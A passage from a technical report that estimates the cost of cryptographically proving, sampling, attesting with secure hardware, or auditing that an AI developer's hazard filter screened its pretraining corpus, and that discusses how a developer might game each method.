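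Packing also spreads the work of proving the weights over more text. In proofs of a fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues increased the input from 64 to 2,048 tokens. The time needed to show that the weights matched their commitment stayed at about 11.5 seconds, while the time for the intermediate values rose from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. The total proof time rose from 38 to 253 seconds, so the time per token fell from 0.59 to 0.12 seconds. A proof of a classifier involves no training step, but it also uses fixed weights.

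Proving that the classifier ran on several short documents is easier than proving that it ran on one long document of the same total length, because tokens in different documents do not attend to each other. Attention compares about 4.2 million pairs of tokens in one document of 2,048 tokens, and a total of about 1 million in four documents of 512 tokens each. If documents are packed into one input, the proof has to enforce the boundaries between them, because otherwise text from a harmless document could lower a hazardous document's score.

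Memory limits how many documents fit in one proof. DeepProve used 60 gigabytes of RAM for 64 tokens and 260 gigabytes for 1,024. One fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model did not fit on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory but ran on one with 80. A developer with a small classifier could fit more documents in each proof, but would still need a very large number of proofs to cover a corpus.

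A hazard filter also needs different secrecy from most existing applications. *zkLLMPoT* hides the model's weights but lets the auditor choose and see the text. With a hazard filter, the verifier should see the weights if possible, but must not see the documents. The prover therefore has to commit to the tokens, which *zkLLMPoT* avoids by having the auditor check them directly. If the weights are public, though, the verifier can check those directly in one pass through a few hundred million numbers, and the prover would not have to open a commitment to them.

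### How much a smaller classifier saves

Some small classifiers filter as well as larger ones, and proving that they ran takes less time. For short inputs, proving time is nearly proportional to the model's size. With 16 tokens, Yoon and colleagues' proofs took 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small, 222 for Medium and 526 for Large. Large has about six times as many parameters as Small and took five times as long.

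The saving is smaller for longer inputs. *zkLLMPoT* took 41 to 59 seconds to prove 512 tokens for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model of 13 billion, so roughly ten times the parameters took only about two to three times as long. This fits the formula for matrix products. The number of weights grows with the square of the model's width, but the number of intermediate values grows only in proportion to the width, and intermediate values account for more of the work when the input is long.

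FlashProve's speed gives a rough estimate of how fast ModernBERT-Large could be proved. ModernBERT-Large has 395 million parameters, about a 43rd of the number that Llama 4 Maverick uses for each token. If proving time depended only on parameters, the proving speed would be about 4,700 tokens per second. But ModernBERT-Large has 28 layers of width 1,024, while Maverick has 48 of width 5,120, so it should produce about a ninth as many intermediate values per token. Scaling by intermediate values instead gives about 940 tokens per second, which is a safer estimate.

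At that rate, a 500-token document would take about half a second on one H100. With DeepProve on a server processor, the same document would take nearly three minutes even for the smaller GPT-2. The choice of prover and hardware therefore matters far more than whether the classifier is small or somewhat larger. The faster estimate assumes someone adapts FlashProve to encoders and to hidden documents, and either change could slow FlashProve down.

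### Rounding the model to whole numbers

Neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, which store a fraction together with an exponent. Proving floating-point arithmetic is slow because the proof has to check how each operation adjusts the exponent and rounds the result. Yoon and colleagues estimated that proving the main matrix products in one layer of a 14-billion-parameter model would take 34 hours for a single token. Proving them with whole numbers took 95 seconds.

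*Quantisation* is the rounding of a model's weights and intermediate values to whole numbers. In a simple version with b bits, the developer divides each value by a scale s and rounds the result:

s = largest absolute value / (2<sup>b−1</sup> − 1)

With 8 bits and a largest value of 12.7, the scale s is 12.7 / 127 = 0.1. A value of 3.14 becomes the whole number 31, which stands for 3.1. With 16 bits, s is about 0.0004 and the same value becomes 8,101, which stands for 3.1398. But if one outlier in the same group reaches 1,270, the 8-bit scale becomes 10 and 3.14 rounds to zero.

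Yoon and colleagues tested how much rounding damages nine language models. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. When they rounded the weights to 8 bits and kept the intermediate values (*activations*) at 16, perplexity rose by less than about 20 percent. With 16-bit weights and 8-bit activations, it rose more than tenfold in most models. Most needed activations of at least 12 or 14 bits to stay close to their original performance.

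Activations are harder to round well than weights because they change with every text, while the developer knows all the weights in advance. Computing a new scale for each token helps a great deal. At 12 bits, one model with 8 billion parameters had a perplexity of 17.30 with fixed scales and 9.13 with per-token scales, compared with 9.12 for the unrounded model. But the proof would then have to cover the calculation of every scale, so provers generally use fixed ones.

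Lookup tables can do even more damage. In one part of a 7-billion-parameter model, the inputs to the inverse square root ranged from 0 to about 65,461. A 16-bit table, which has 65,536 entries, divided that range into steps of about 1, and two thirds of the inputs rounded to zero. Replacing the model's non-linear functions with 16-bit tables multiplied its perplexity by about 1,500. Switching only the inverse square roots to 24-bit tables restored almost all of its performance. GPT-2 did well with 16-bit tables throughout, which is encouraging for small classifiers, but a developer would still have to check each model.

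Coarser rounding might at least be expected to make proofs faster, but Yoon and colleagues found almost no saving:

| Weights | Activations | Tables for GELU and softmax | Proving time for GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 16 bits | 16 bits | 103–104 s |
| 8 bits | 16 bits | 16 bits | 103 s |
| 16 bits | 8 bits | 16 bits | 106 s |
| 16 bits | 16 bits | 8 bits | 105 s |
| 16 bits | 16 bits | 24 bits | 266 s |

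A multiplication in a large finite field takes the same work whether its inputs have 8 bits or 16, and the number of multiplications doesn't change. Shrinking the tables from 16 bits to 8 saved less than a second of table work, too little to affect the total. The 24-bit tables were slow because each has nearly 17 million entries. Table work depends mainly on table size, so packing many documents into one proof should spread that work across them.

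A developer using a prover like DeepProve therefore has no reason to accept a coarsely rounded classifier. This is less clear for provers that use small fields. The sum of a thousand products of 16-bit numbers can need about 41 bits, which does not fit in a 31-bit field. The prover would have to split each number into several parts, which takes much more work.

The fastest published systems also round more coarsely. According to Xia and colleagues, Attestable's prover multiplies 8-bit whole numbers. 杨 reports that the rounded weights of the 400-billion-parameter model in FlashProve's test take up 232 gigabytes, or fewer than 5 bits per parameter. Finer scales can make such rounding less harmful than it was in Yoon and colleagues' tests. Still, a developer who wants these speeds should first test how this much rounding affects its classifier.

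### The rounded model is the filter

Suppose a classifier has read a page of sourdough instructions, and its last layer multiplies the activations 2.26, −1.36 and 0.54 by the weights −1.5, 1.0 and 0.4. The raw score is

−3.39 − 1.36 + 0.216 = −4.534

This corresponds to a probability of 0.0106. O'Brien and colleagues' threshold was 0.0105, so the filter would remove the page. If rounding turns the activations into 2.3, −1.4 and 0.5, the raw score becomes

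−3.45 − 1.4 + 0.2 = −4.65

The probability is now 0.0095, and the recipe stays in the training data.

As with fastText, the prover can skip the exponential and compare the raw score with ln(0.0105 / 0.9895), or −4.546. This comparison adds little work. Yoon and colleagues built a similar proof, in which a provider shows that a hidden score computed from a text's least likely tokens is below a public limit. Proving this took about 3 seconds for any length from 64 to 4,096 tokens, and most of that time went into two lookup tables that many documents could share. The 3 seconds do not include proving the language model that produced the tokens' probabilities.

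Yoon and colleagues measured how rounding affects a decision similar to a classifier's, though they did not test a classifier. They used the original and rounded versions of five models to select the 20 percent of tokens that were hardest for each version to predict. With 16-bit weights and activations, between 97 and 98.5 percent of the selections matched. With 12 bits, 73 to 95 percent matched. Rounding changed some decisions near the cut-off even when the model's average performance was almost the same. The effect on a hazard filter depends on how many hazardous documents score close to its threshold.

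The developer therefore has to measure recall on the rounded model. Suppose the original catches 950 of 1,000 hazardous test documents. Rounding moves 30 of these below the threshold and 10 that the original missed above it. The rounded model catches 930, so recall falls from 95 percent to 93 percent in the proved filter. Choosing the threshold after rounding may recover the lost recall, but the filter would then probably remove more harmless text.

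The test and calibration documents should include unusual text. The developer uses sample documents to set the scales and table ranges, and a prover with fixed tables replaces any input outside a table's range with the nearest endpoint. Yoon and colleagues used samples from Wikipedia, and at 16 bits the same scales also worked well on ordinary web pages. Chemical notation or badly scanned manuals might produce more extreme values. If the samples include no such text, the classifier could make its worst errors on the documents that are most important to classify correctly.

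The developer also has to run the rounded model on the corpus, to remove any documents that it flags but the original model passes. This need not be extra work. Xia and colleagues suggest that if a model runs in a whole-number format that the prover can use directly, it can produce the intermediate values needed for the proof as it runs. Computing those values separately took up to 44 percent of the proving time in their zkLLM tests, and two thirds of the total in the DeepProve test on a server processor. Developers usually train a hazard classifier themselves, so they could choose such a format from the start and train the classifier to work well in it.

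## A worked comparison on one corpus

With the fastest published provers, proving that a 395-million-parameter classifier had scored all the pretraining text in *Deep Ignorance* would take 30,000 to 150,000 hours on one H100. Training the language model took 15,632 H100-hours. If the classifier scored only the documents that the blocklist flags, the proof would take 5,000 to 26,000 hours. Proving that a blocklist or a fastText classifier alone had run would take a few thousand hours on an ordinary server. These estimates are rough, but a developer can redo each step of the calculation with its own numbers.

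### How much text the classifier has to read

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained on 409,935,485 web documents containing about 500 billion tokens, then annealed on another 50 billion. The 15,632 hours cover both phases, but the estimates below cover only pretraining unless they mention annealing.

The blocklist flagged 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents, or 34.5 million. O'Brien and colleagues do not report how long these documents were, but the length follows from the computation the second stage used. A classifier performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads, and the second stage used 6.92 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, so

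tokens classified = 6.92 × 10<sup>19</sup> / (2 × 395 million) ≈ 88 billion

Flagged documents therefore make up 8.4 percent of the corpus by number but 17.5 percent by length. They average about 2,540 tokens, compared with 1,100 for the rest. The difference is plausible, since a long document has more chances to contain two listed terms. The operation count may include padding, in which case the true number of tokens is lower. If flagged documents were of average length, they would contain 42 billion tokens.

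The flagged documents are longer than average, so putting a blocklist in front of the classifier reduces the number of documents to be classified by a factor of 12 but the amount of text by a factor of only 5.7. A developer who drops every flagged document therefore loses about a sixth of its text.

### Blocklist alone and fastText alone

If a token averages four characters, the corpus is 2 terabytes, and the documents that the blocklist clears are 1.65 terabytes. The automaton makes one or two moves per character, and each move needs one lookup. If the prover has to commit to three numbers per lookup, the proof covers between 6.6 and 11.6 trillion numbers, including one for each character of the cleared text.

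The commitments would take 3,200 to 5,600 hours at the server speed that Xia and colleagues cite, about 580,000 numbers per second. The lookups should add only a few hundred hours, because DeepProve's speed on GPT-2 implies two to three million lookups per second.

FastText needs about 12 lookups per word. If it keeps nearly the whole corpus, it has to score 333 billion words, which takes 4 trillion lookups and 14 trillion committed numbers. The total is about 7,000 server-hours. Replacing fastText with the blocklist would save at most about 4,000 server-hours, which is small compared with the server-hours a neural classifier would need.

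Both estimates are untested and could be far too low. At the price of the virus-scanning proof, the blocklist proof would cost about 3 million dollars, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' computing contract for all their pretraining runs was 476,000 dollars. A prover designed for a short list of terms should cost much less to run, but a developer should test one on a few gigabytes before promising a proof for the whole corpus.

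### The neural classifier

The oldest of the large provers, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens for a model of 13 billion parameters. Suppose that proving time is proportional to the number of parameters. For a classifier of 395 million,

seconds per token = (803 / 2,048) × (395 million / 13 billion) ≈ 0.012

Multiplying by 88 billion tokens gives about 290,000 hours for the two-stage filter, or 18 times the training hours. All 500 billion tokens would take about 1.65 million hours, or 106 times the training hours. But zkLLM ran on an A100, while the training hours are for the newer H100. If proving is twice as fast on an H100, the multiples fall to 9 and 53.

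*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports another measurement of zkLLM, in which the prover took 388 seconds for a model of 7 billion parameters. That is 55 seconds per billion parameters, similar to the 62 for the larger model, though the two inputs may have differed in length.

Scaling by parameter count is the weak step. *zkLLMPoT* compares models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and proving the largest took only 8.3 times as long as proving the smallest. Scaling down from the largest gives 4 seconds to prove that a 395-million-parameter classifier processed 512 tokens, which can't be right for that prover because the 125-million-parameter model took 15.7 seconds. Interpolating between the two measured sizes gives about 27 seconds, or 0.052 seconds per token.

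The same problem explains the gap between FlashProve's two speed estimates for this classifier, which are 4,700 tokens per second based on parameter count and 940 based on intermediate values.

| Basis of the estimate | Chip | Seconds per token | Hours, flagged documents only | Hours, all documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, scaled by parameters | A100 | 0.012 | 290,000 | 1.65 million |
| *zkLLMPoT*, interpolated between model sizes | A100 | 0.052 | 1.3 million | 7.2 million |
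| Attestable, scaled by parameters | H100 | 0.00024 | 6,000 | 34,000 |
| FlashProve, scaled by parameters | H100 | 0.00021 | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| FlashProve, scaled by intermediate values | H100 | 0.0011 | 26,000 | 148,000 |

The last row is the safest guide to what a developer could achieve once someone has adapted FlashProve to this task. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model for about 5 days on 128 H100s. On the same chips, the two proofs in that row would take about 8 and 48 days.

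The developer can generate the proofs while the model trains. Before training, it would run the rounded classifier, remove every document that fails, and publish the commitment. Classifying all 500 billion tokens would take only about 200 H100-hours at the efficiency of O'Brien and colleagues' training runs.

Real systems seldom reach that efficiency, though. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering run occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours, while the classifier's operations would have taken about 38 GPU-hours at training speed. The GPUs may have spent much of the run waiting for CPUs to search for keywords or load text. A proving system that has to read millions of documents could lose time the same way.

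### Which assumptions change the answer

| Change in assumption | Effect on the classifier's proving time |
|---|---|
| FlashProve or Attestable instead of zkLLM | Divides it by about 50 |
| Scaling by something better than parameter count | Multiplies it by 4 to 5 |
| Chunks of 8,192 tokens instead of 512 | Multiplies it by up to 10 |
| zkLLM's public code, as Xia and colleagues ran it | Multiplies the zkLLM estimate by 3.5 |
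| H100 instead of A100 | Divides it by perhaps 2 |
| Flagged documents of average length | Divides the two-stage estimate by 2 |

The choice of prover matters most. Even the two-stage filter would be impractical with zkLLM, but a prover as fast as FlashProve would make it practical for a large model.

Proving time also depends on chunk length. In *zkLLMPoT*, softmax took 56 to 64 percent of the proving time for 512 tokens. If every token attends to every other, using chunks of 8,192 tokens, ModernBERT's maximum, instead of 512 would multiply the softmax work per token by 16 and the total proving time per token by about ten. Cutting the chunks from 512 to 256 tokens could reduce proving time by around 30 percent, but might also reduce recall.

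The estimates also assume that the developer packs short documents together. When Yoon and colleagues increased the input from 4 to 32 tokens, the time per token fell by more than three quarters.

The percentage that proving adds to the training computation also depends on the model's size. Training computation grows with the number of parameters, but the computation for proving the filter stays the same. O'Brien and colleagues' model has only 6.9 billion parameters. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same text would take about 160,000 H100-hours, and the two-stage proof would add 26,000 hours, or 16 percent. For a 400-billion-parameter model, the two-stage proof would add 3 percent, and proving the classifier on all the text would add 16 percent. These figures assume that every parameter is active for every token. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token takes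 less computation to train, so the proof adds a larger percentage.

The developer can also use the same proof for every model it trains on the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues trained several, and researchers who compare many small models could spread the cost of one proof across them.

### Proving a document harmless or dropping it

Removed documents need no proof, so a developer using the two-stage filter has to prove the classifier's score only for the flagged documents it keeps. The 26,000 hours are therefore a maximum, which the developer would reach only by keeping every flagged document.

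The number of documents that still need a proof depends on the classifier's threshold. O'Brien and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.5 removed 0.94 percent of all pretraining documents, which was 11 percent of the flagged ones. In the annealing data, the same threshold removed 22 percent of the flagged documents, and their usual threshold of 0.0105 removed 53 percent. They do not give the pretraining share for 0.0105, but these figures suggest that it therefore probably removed between a quarter and a half of the flagged documents.

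| Treatment of flagged documents | Documents removed | Documents to prove | Tokens to prove | H100-hours at 940 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep those scoring below 0.5 | 3.9 million | 30.7 million | 78 billion | 23,000 |
| Keep those scoring below 0.0105 | 9–17 million | 17–26 million | 44–66 billion | 13,000–19,000 |
| Drop all of them | 34.5 million | None | None | None |

So a stricter threshold makes it less work to prove that the filter ran, which is convenient for safety. The developer can reduce the work further by also dropping documents that the classifier would have cleared. The extreme case is the last row, which uses the blocklist alone.

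Whether it pays to keep a document depends on three quantities: v, the document's value to the model; r, the value of the text that would replace it; and c, the cost of the proof. The developer should prove the document harmless only if

v − r > c

An average flagged document takes 2.7 seconds to prove on an H100 and 0.26 seconds to train on. If the developer has other web text of similar quality, v − r is close to zero and dropping the document is the obvious choice. O'Brien and colleagues replaced the dropped documents even more simply, by training their filtered models on the remaining ones for slightly more than one pass, so that every model was trained on the same number of tokens.

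The conclusion is the same for the whole corpus. Saving the 30.7 million documents in the first row would take 23,000 H100-hours, which is enough to train the same model on another 810 billion tokens, so few developers with a model of this size would choose the proofs.

If the verifier sets the blocklist, the cost of proof therefore encourages a developer to remove too much. Removing more documents can't lower the filter's recall, but it does discard harmless text. Judging by the language model's labels on a sample, about 31 million of the 34.5 million flagged documents are harmless, and they contain about 78 billion tokens. Many of them presumably concern biology and medicine, so general tests could miss much of the damage. A company building a model for hospitals would notice it sooner than one building a model for programmers.

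For a company like that, v − r may be large enough to justify the proofs. The developer can also limit the proofs to its most valuable text. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar for a different reason. For one of their models, they used the blocklist alone in pretraining and both filter stages in annealing, where almost a quarter of the tokens came from academic papers. To keep the amount of science about the same, they replaced the removed papers and other documents with ones that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared.

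The classifier read about 10 billion tokens in the annealing phase. Proving that it ran on those tokens would take about 2,900 H100-hours, or 19 percent of the training time, compared with 26,000 hours for the flagged pretraining text. This model did well in tests, so a developer training a small model should first estimate the compute needed for the mixed design, though one experiment can't establish that it is best.

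### Letting the developer write the list

The incentive reverses if the developer chooses the blocklist. For each additional percent of documents that the list flags, the developer has to either use about 3,100 H100-hours to prove them harmless or drop them and lose about 9 billion harmless tokens. It can avoid both by deleting terms from the list.

Suppose the baking list contains "starter". The word also appears on restaurant menus and in articles about car engines, so the list flags thousands of pages that have nothing to do with bread. If the developer deletes the term, they no longer have to prove those pages harmless. But a sourdough recipe whose only term on the list was "starter" then enters the training data without going through the classifier.

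Some deletions, such as "bioinformatics", would probably improve O'Brien and colleagues' list. But the savings continue after the developer has deleted all such terms. An empty list flags nothing, so every document passes the first stage and the classifier never runs. The proof would still be valid, and the developer could truthfully say that its filter included a 395-million-parameter neural classifier.

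Raising the number of terms needed to flag a document has the same effect as shortening the list. A verifier therefore has to hold both the list and that number fixed, or at least measure how many hazardous documents the first stage clears, because the classifier's threshold and recall don't affect documents that never reach it.

A classifier that scores every document has no such gap, but proving that it ran takes 5.7 times as long as proving that it ran on all the flagged documents. The table below compares the designs with the classifier at 940 tokens per second and a threshold of 0.0105. Server-hours and H100-hours are not equivalent, and a blocklist or fastText prover would probably also run faster on a GPU.

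| Design | Proving cost | Recall | Harmless text lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist alone | 3,000–6,000 server-hours | 98% on scientific papers and rewrites, unknown on the web | About 31 million documents |
| fastText alone | About 7,000 server-hours | Not measured on comparable text | Depends on the threshold, not measured |
| Classifier on everything | About 148,000 H100-hours | Not measured, but at least that of the two-stage filter | At least as much as the two-stage filter |
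| Blocklist, then classifier | The blocklist's cost plus 13,000–19,000 H100-hours | At most the blocklist's | About 5–13 million documents |
| Empty blocklist, then classifier | About 1,000 server-hours, to commit to the text | Zero | None |

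## Keeping a strong filter by proving less or trusting hardware

Proving the neural classifier's score for all the pretraining text would take about 148,000 H100-hours, but proving it for a random sample of 30,000 documents would take about 11. A developer can also use a secure processor to attest that the filter ran, or let an auditor rerun it. Any of these reduces the compute needed to verify a neural classifier so much that switching to a blocklist would save very little. But a sample can miss a small number of unfiltered documents, a secure processor has to be trustworthy, and an auditor gets to read the text.

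### Proving a random sample

The developer publishes the root of a Merkle tree over the retained documents. The root commits the developer to both the documents and the filter's decisions, because the filter is supposed to have passed every document in the tree. A random draw then picks k documents. For each one, the developer proves, without revealing the text, that it is in the tree and scores below the threshold.

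Suppose a share f of the retained documents break the rule, meaning that they score at or above the threshold. One random document is fine with probability 1 − f, and k random documents are all fine with probability (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>. The chance of drawing at least one bad document is therefore

1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>

Setting this to 0.95 gives k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − f), which is roughly 3 / f. If one document in 10,000 breaks the rule, about 30,000 proofs are enough, however large the corpus is. O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist clears 375 million documents. If 1,000 of those break the rule, the developer needs about 1.1 million proofs.

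The times below assume 1,220 tokens per document and the cautious FlashProve estimate of 940 tokens per second.

| Documents that break the rule, out of 375 million | Proofs for a 95% chance of detection | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 320 | 7 minutes |
| 37,500 | 30,000 | 11 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.1 million | 400 hours |
| 10 | 97 million | 35,000 hours |
| 1 | 356 million | 128,000 hours |

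The first row roughly represents a developer who never ran the filter, since O'Brien and colleagues' two-stage filter removed 0.94 percent of documents at a threshold of 0.5. A few minutes of proving would reveal that the developer had skipped it.

The last two rows need a different formula, because the sample is a large part of the corpus and never includes the same document twice. If the sample includes each document with probability p, it catches at least one of m bad documents with probability 1 − (1 − p)<sup>m</sup>. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) uses this formula for audits of private datasets, and *ReplayAudit* (2026) applies it to the steps of a training run. With a 10 percent sample, the chance of catching at least one bad document is more than 99 percent if the corpus contains fifty, but only 10 percent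 if it contains one.

An honest developer can drop every failing document beforehand, so one failed proof is strong evidence of cheating. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes spot checks on companies that train and run models for clients. It argues that the prospect of detection deters cheating because being caught once destroys trust for good. A company with a reputation to protect might not accept even a modest chance of being caught.

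Sampling is much weaker against a developer who wants to keep a few particular documents. Suppose the developer keeps 1,000 virology papers because a pharmaceutical customer needs a model that understands them. A sample of 30,000 documents would catch this only 8 percent of the time. A verifier worried about violations this small could ask for 1.1 million proofs, which would take less than 3 percent of the time spent training O'Brien and colleagues' model. If the developer keeps only ten documents, sampling saves too little to be useful.

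The sample should also be drawn from pieces of text of equal length. Otherwise the developer could join all the virology papers into one enormous document, which the sample would almost certainly miss. Sampling pieces works if the filter removes a document whenever any piece scores too high, as O'Brien and colleagues' filter does, but not if the filter averages the pieces' scores.

### Making the draw fair

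A developer who chose the sample could avoid the bad documents, and if the verifier chose it, everyone else would have to trust the verifier not to collude. Karamuk and colleagues' system therefore uses a public randomness beacon, a network of computers that jointly publish an unpredictable number every three seconds. The developer registers its commitment with several independent servers, and the number published two rounds later determines which documents the developer must open. The system also adds a secret random value to each document's hash so that nobody can use the published hashes to test whether a particular web page is in the corpus.

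A developer could still make several attempts and show only a sample that came out clean, since reordering the documents gives a new commitment and therefore a new sample. If each sample catches the developer with probability P, at least one of g samples misses it with probability 1 − P<sup>g</sup>. With P at 0.95, fourteen secret attempts give the developer a better than even chance of escaping. Karamuk and colleagues' servers therefore refuse a second commitment under the same name, and a verifier should count any document the developer fails to open as a failure. The developer also has to be identifiable, or it could register under another name.

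Their system publishes a hash for every document, at about 67 bytes each, which would come to 25 gigabytes for 375 million documents. A Merkle tree, which they leave to future work, would replace these hashes with one short root and about 29 hashes for each sampled document.

A developer can also weaken sampling, but not a full proof, by adding harmless documents to the tree and never training on them. This makes the bad documents rarer, and doubling the size of the tree this way halves f. A proof that training used exactly the committed documents would rule this out.

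### Concentrating on suspicious documents

Weighting the sample towards suspicious documents helps only if the developer can't hide which ones are suspicious. The developer could commit to each document's score and let the verifier draw more heavily from those just below the threshold. But a developer smuggling in virology papers would commit to very low scores for them, so the verifier would rarely sample them.

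A blocklist proved on every document would be harder to evade. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 smuggled papers contain two listed terms. With the classifier's threshold at 0.5, about 30.7 million documents that the blocklist flags stay in the corpus. Proving the classifier's score for a sample of 102,000 of them would give a 95 percent chance of catching at least one smuggled paper. This would take about 77 H100-hours, including the extra time needed because flagged documents are longer than average, compared with 400 for an unweighted sample.

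However, proving the blocklist on the rest of the corpus takes 3,000 to 6,000 server-hours, far more than the weighting saves. The weighting makes sense only for a developer who is already proving a blocklist for another reason. Some of the draws should also remain unweighted, because a developer who knows the weighting will choose papers that the blocklist clears.

### A signed statement from a secure processor

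A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a computer that the processor isolates and encrypts, so even the machine's operator can't read or change what runs there. Intel and AMD build this into their server processors, and Nvidia builds a version into recent graphics chips. In a process called *attestation*, the processor uses a secret key it holds to sign statements about the program it has loaded.

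Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used attestation to show that a given model had achieved a given score on a safety test. For a hazard filter, the process would be as follows:

1. The developer and the verifier agree on a program that contains the filter. The verifier builds the program itself and notes its hash.
2. The developer starts the program in the protected environment, where the processor hashes it.
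3. The program scores each document and builds a Merkle tree of those it retains.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the hash of the program, the hash of the classifier's weights, the threshold, the root of the tree, and a random number from the verifier that prevents the developer from reusing an old statement.
5. The verifier checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with its own.

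Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built most of this in *PAL\*M*, for an Intel processor with an Nvidia H100. Their system can attest that one dataset resulted from running a given program, such as a hazard filter, on another. It can also attest that a model was trained on a given dataset, so a verifier could follow the documents from the filter into the model. They have not yet extended this to training across many machines, which a large model needs.

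### How much slower the filter runs

Published measurements of neural networks on protected graphics chips vary widely. All of them are for models that generate text.

| Source | Chip | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | 4–8% lower throughput |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) | H100 | 21–30% longer response times |
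| Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | B200 | 1–3% lower throughput if well configured, 30–40% if not |

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, attribute the slowdown to encrypting everything that passes between the graphics chip and the main processor. The chip calculates as fast as before, but each instruction sent to it takes about 12 microseconds longer. The overhead was large when the software waited for a result after every generated token. *EnclaveX* (2026) likewise found that on Nvidia's H200 the overhead shrinks as batches and inputs grow.

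A classifier should therefore do well, because it reads large batches of text and returns only one or two numbers for each piece. Sending all 500 billion tokens of O'Brien and colleagues' corpus to the chip, at four bytes each, would take ten minutes or less at the encrypted speeds Asad and Grunseid measured. Even if scoring the corpus took 2,880 GPU-hours, as O'Brien and colleagues' slow two-stage run did, an overhead of 3 to 30 percent would add only about 90 to 860 GPU-hours.

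The overhead depends little on how many multiplications the filter performs, so a blocklist gains almost nothing from being simple, because it has to load and hash the same text. Chantasantitam and colleagues found that signing took about a second and that hashing took about 2.5 milliseconds per record, regardless of what the program did with the record. When they prepared a collection of books for training by reading it from disk, this hashing made the job take 60 percent longer. The job took only 0.4 percent longer when they first loaded the whole collection into protected memory.

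The method used for data on disk was slow because training reads records in random order, and the hash had to come out the same in any order. A filter reads each document once, so it could probably use a faster method. Even at 2.5 milliseconds per document, hashing the whole web corpus would take under 300 processor-hours. A blocklist and a neural classifier would each need the same amount of extra work, which is a large percentage increase for the blocklist but a small one for the classifier.

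### Trusting the processor

The verifier has to trust the manufacturer's design, its handling of the secret keys, and the low-level software on the chip. Anyone who extracts a signing key can sign a false statement about any filter, and the signature will look genuine.

In October 2025, researchers disclosed an attack that extracts secret keys from the protected environments of current Intel and AMD servers (The Hacker News, 2025). Chuang, Seto and colleagues carried out the attack, described in *TEE.fail*, with physical access and equipment costing less than $1,000. They obtained attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and signing keys from a program running inside the protected environment on AMD machines. They also used an Intel attestation key to pass Nvidia's check while running work on a graphics chip with no protection. Intel told them that a software update can't fix the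 underlying weakness.

Intel and AMD treat physical attacks as out of scope for these products and leave physical security to whoever runs the data centre. That is reasonable for a bank renting a server from a cloud company it trusts, but it is a serious problem for a hazard filter, because the verifier doesn't trust the developer, who may own the machine.

One remedy is to accept statements only from processors known to be in a secure place, such as an independent company's data centre. The verifier then has to trust that company, so a cloud provider with a large investment in the developer would be a poor choice. Some attacks also work without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from an older generation of AMD server processors.

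Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same job on hardware from several manufacturers. They warn that this makes leaks more likely, because breaking any one system exposes the data. That risk matters less when a developer filters its own corpus on its own machines, because the developer already has the data. The verifier could require statements from both an Intel and an AMD machine, so that a cheating developer would have to break both.

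A neural classifier would normally still need a graphics chip, and *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* calls Nvidia's protection system for its graphics chips proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect. Blocklists and fastText classifiers run well on an ordinary processor, so the verifier has one fewer system to trust.

### Letting an auditor rerun the filter

An auditor with access to the documents can check that they match the published root, then run the filter on them. This requires no cryptographic proof of the scores or special hardware. Scoring the whole corpus could take as little as 200 H100-hours, and scoring 30,000 documents could take about a minute.

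The developer gives up secrecy, because the auditor sees text that may be private, licensed or commercially valuable. Checking only a sample limits the exposure, since 30,000 documents are less than 0.01% of the corpus. The auditor could also work on the developer's premises, but it would need to bring its own computer or have a reason to trust the developer's. Everyone else has to take the auditor's word for the result.

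In return, the auditor can read some of the sampled documents to estimate how much hazardous text the filter missed. No proof can show this, and nobody has measured it for O'Brien and colleagues' blocklist on web pages.

An auditor who reruns a neural classifier may get slightly different scores. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding 0.4 again still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Graphics chips split long sums into parts, and how they split them depends on the chip, the software and the number of texts in a batch. *EigenAI* (2026) found that outputs always matched exactly on the same type of chip and never matched between an A100 and an H100.

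These differences are predictable. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that a rerun matches exactly if the auditor uses the same type of chip, the same software and settings, and the same batch size. The only exceptions were a few routines that add parts of a sum in whatever order they finish. The developer would have to record its setup once and the size of every batch. The auditor could also do without the same type of chip, because Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces several Nvidia chips' results on an ordinary processor. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) did the same for matrix multiplication. Such programs are slow, but an auditor checking a sample could accept that.

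Developers can also prevent the differences. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), Cooper, Jeong and colleagues fixed the order of additions in a model's main matrix products and got identical results from those layers on three types of chip. The Chinese developer DeepSeek already uses routines whose results don't depend on the batch, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that they slow the model very little.

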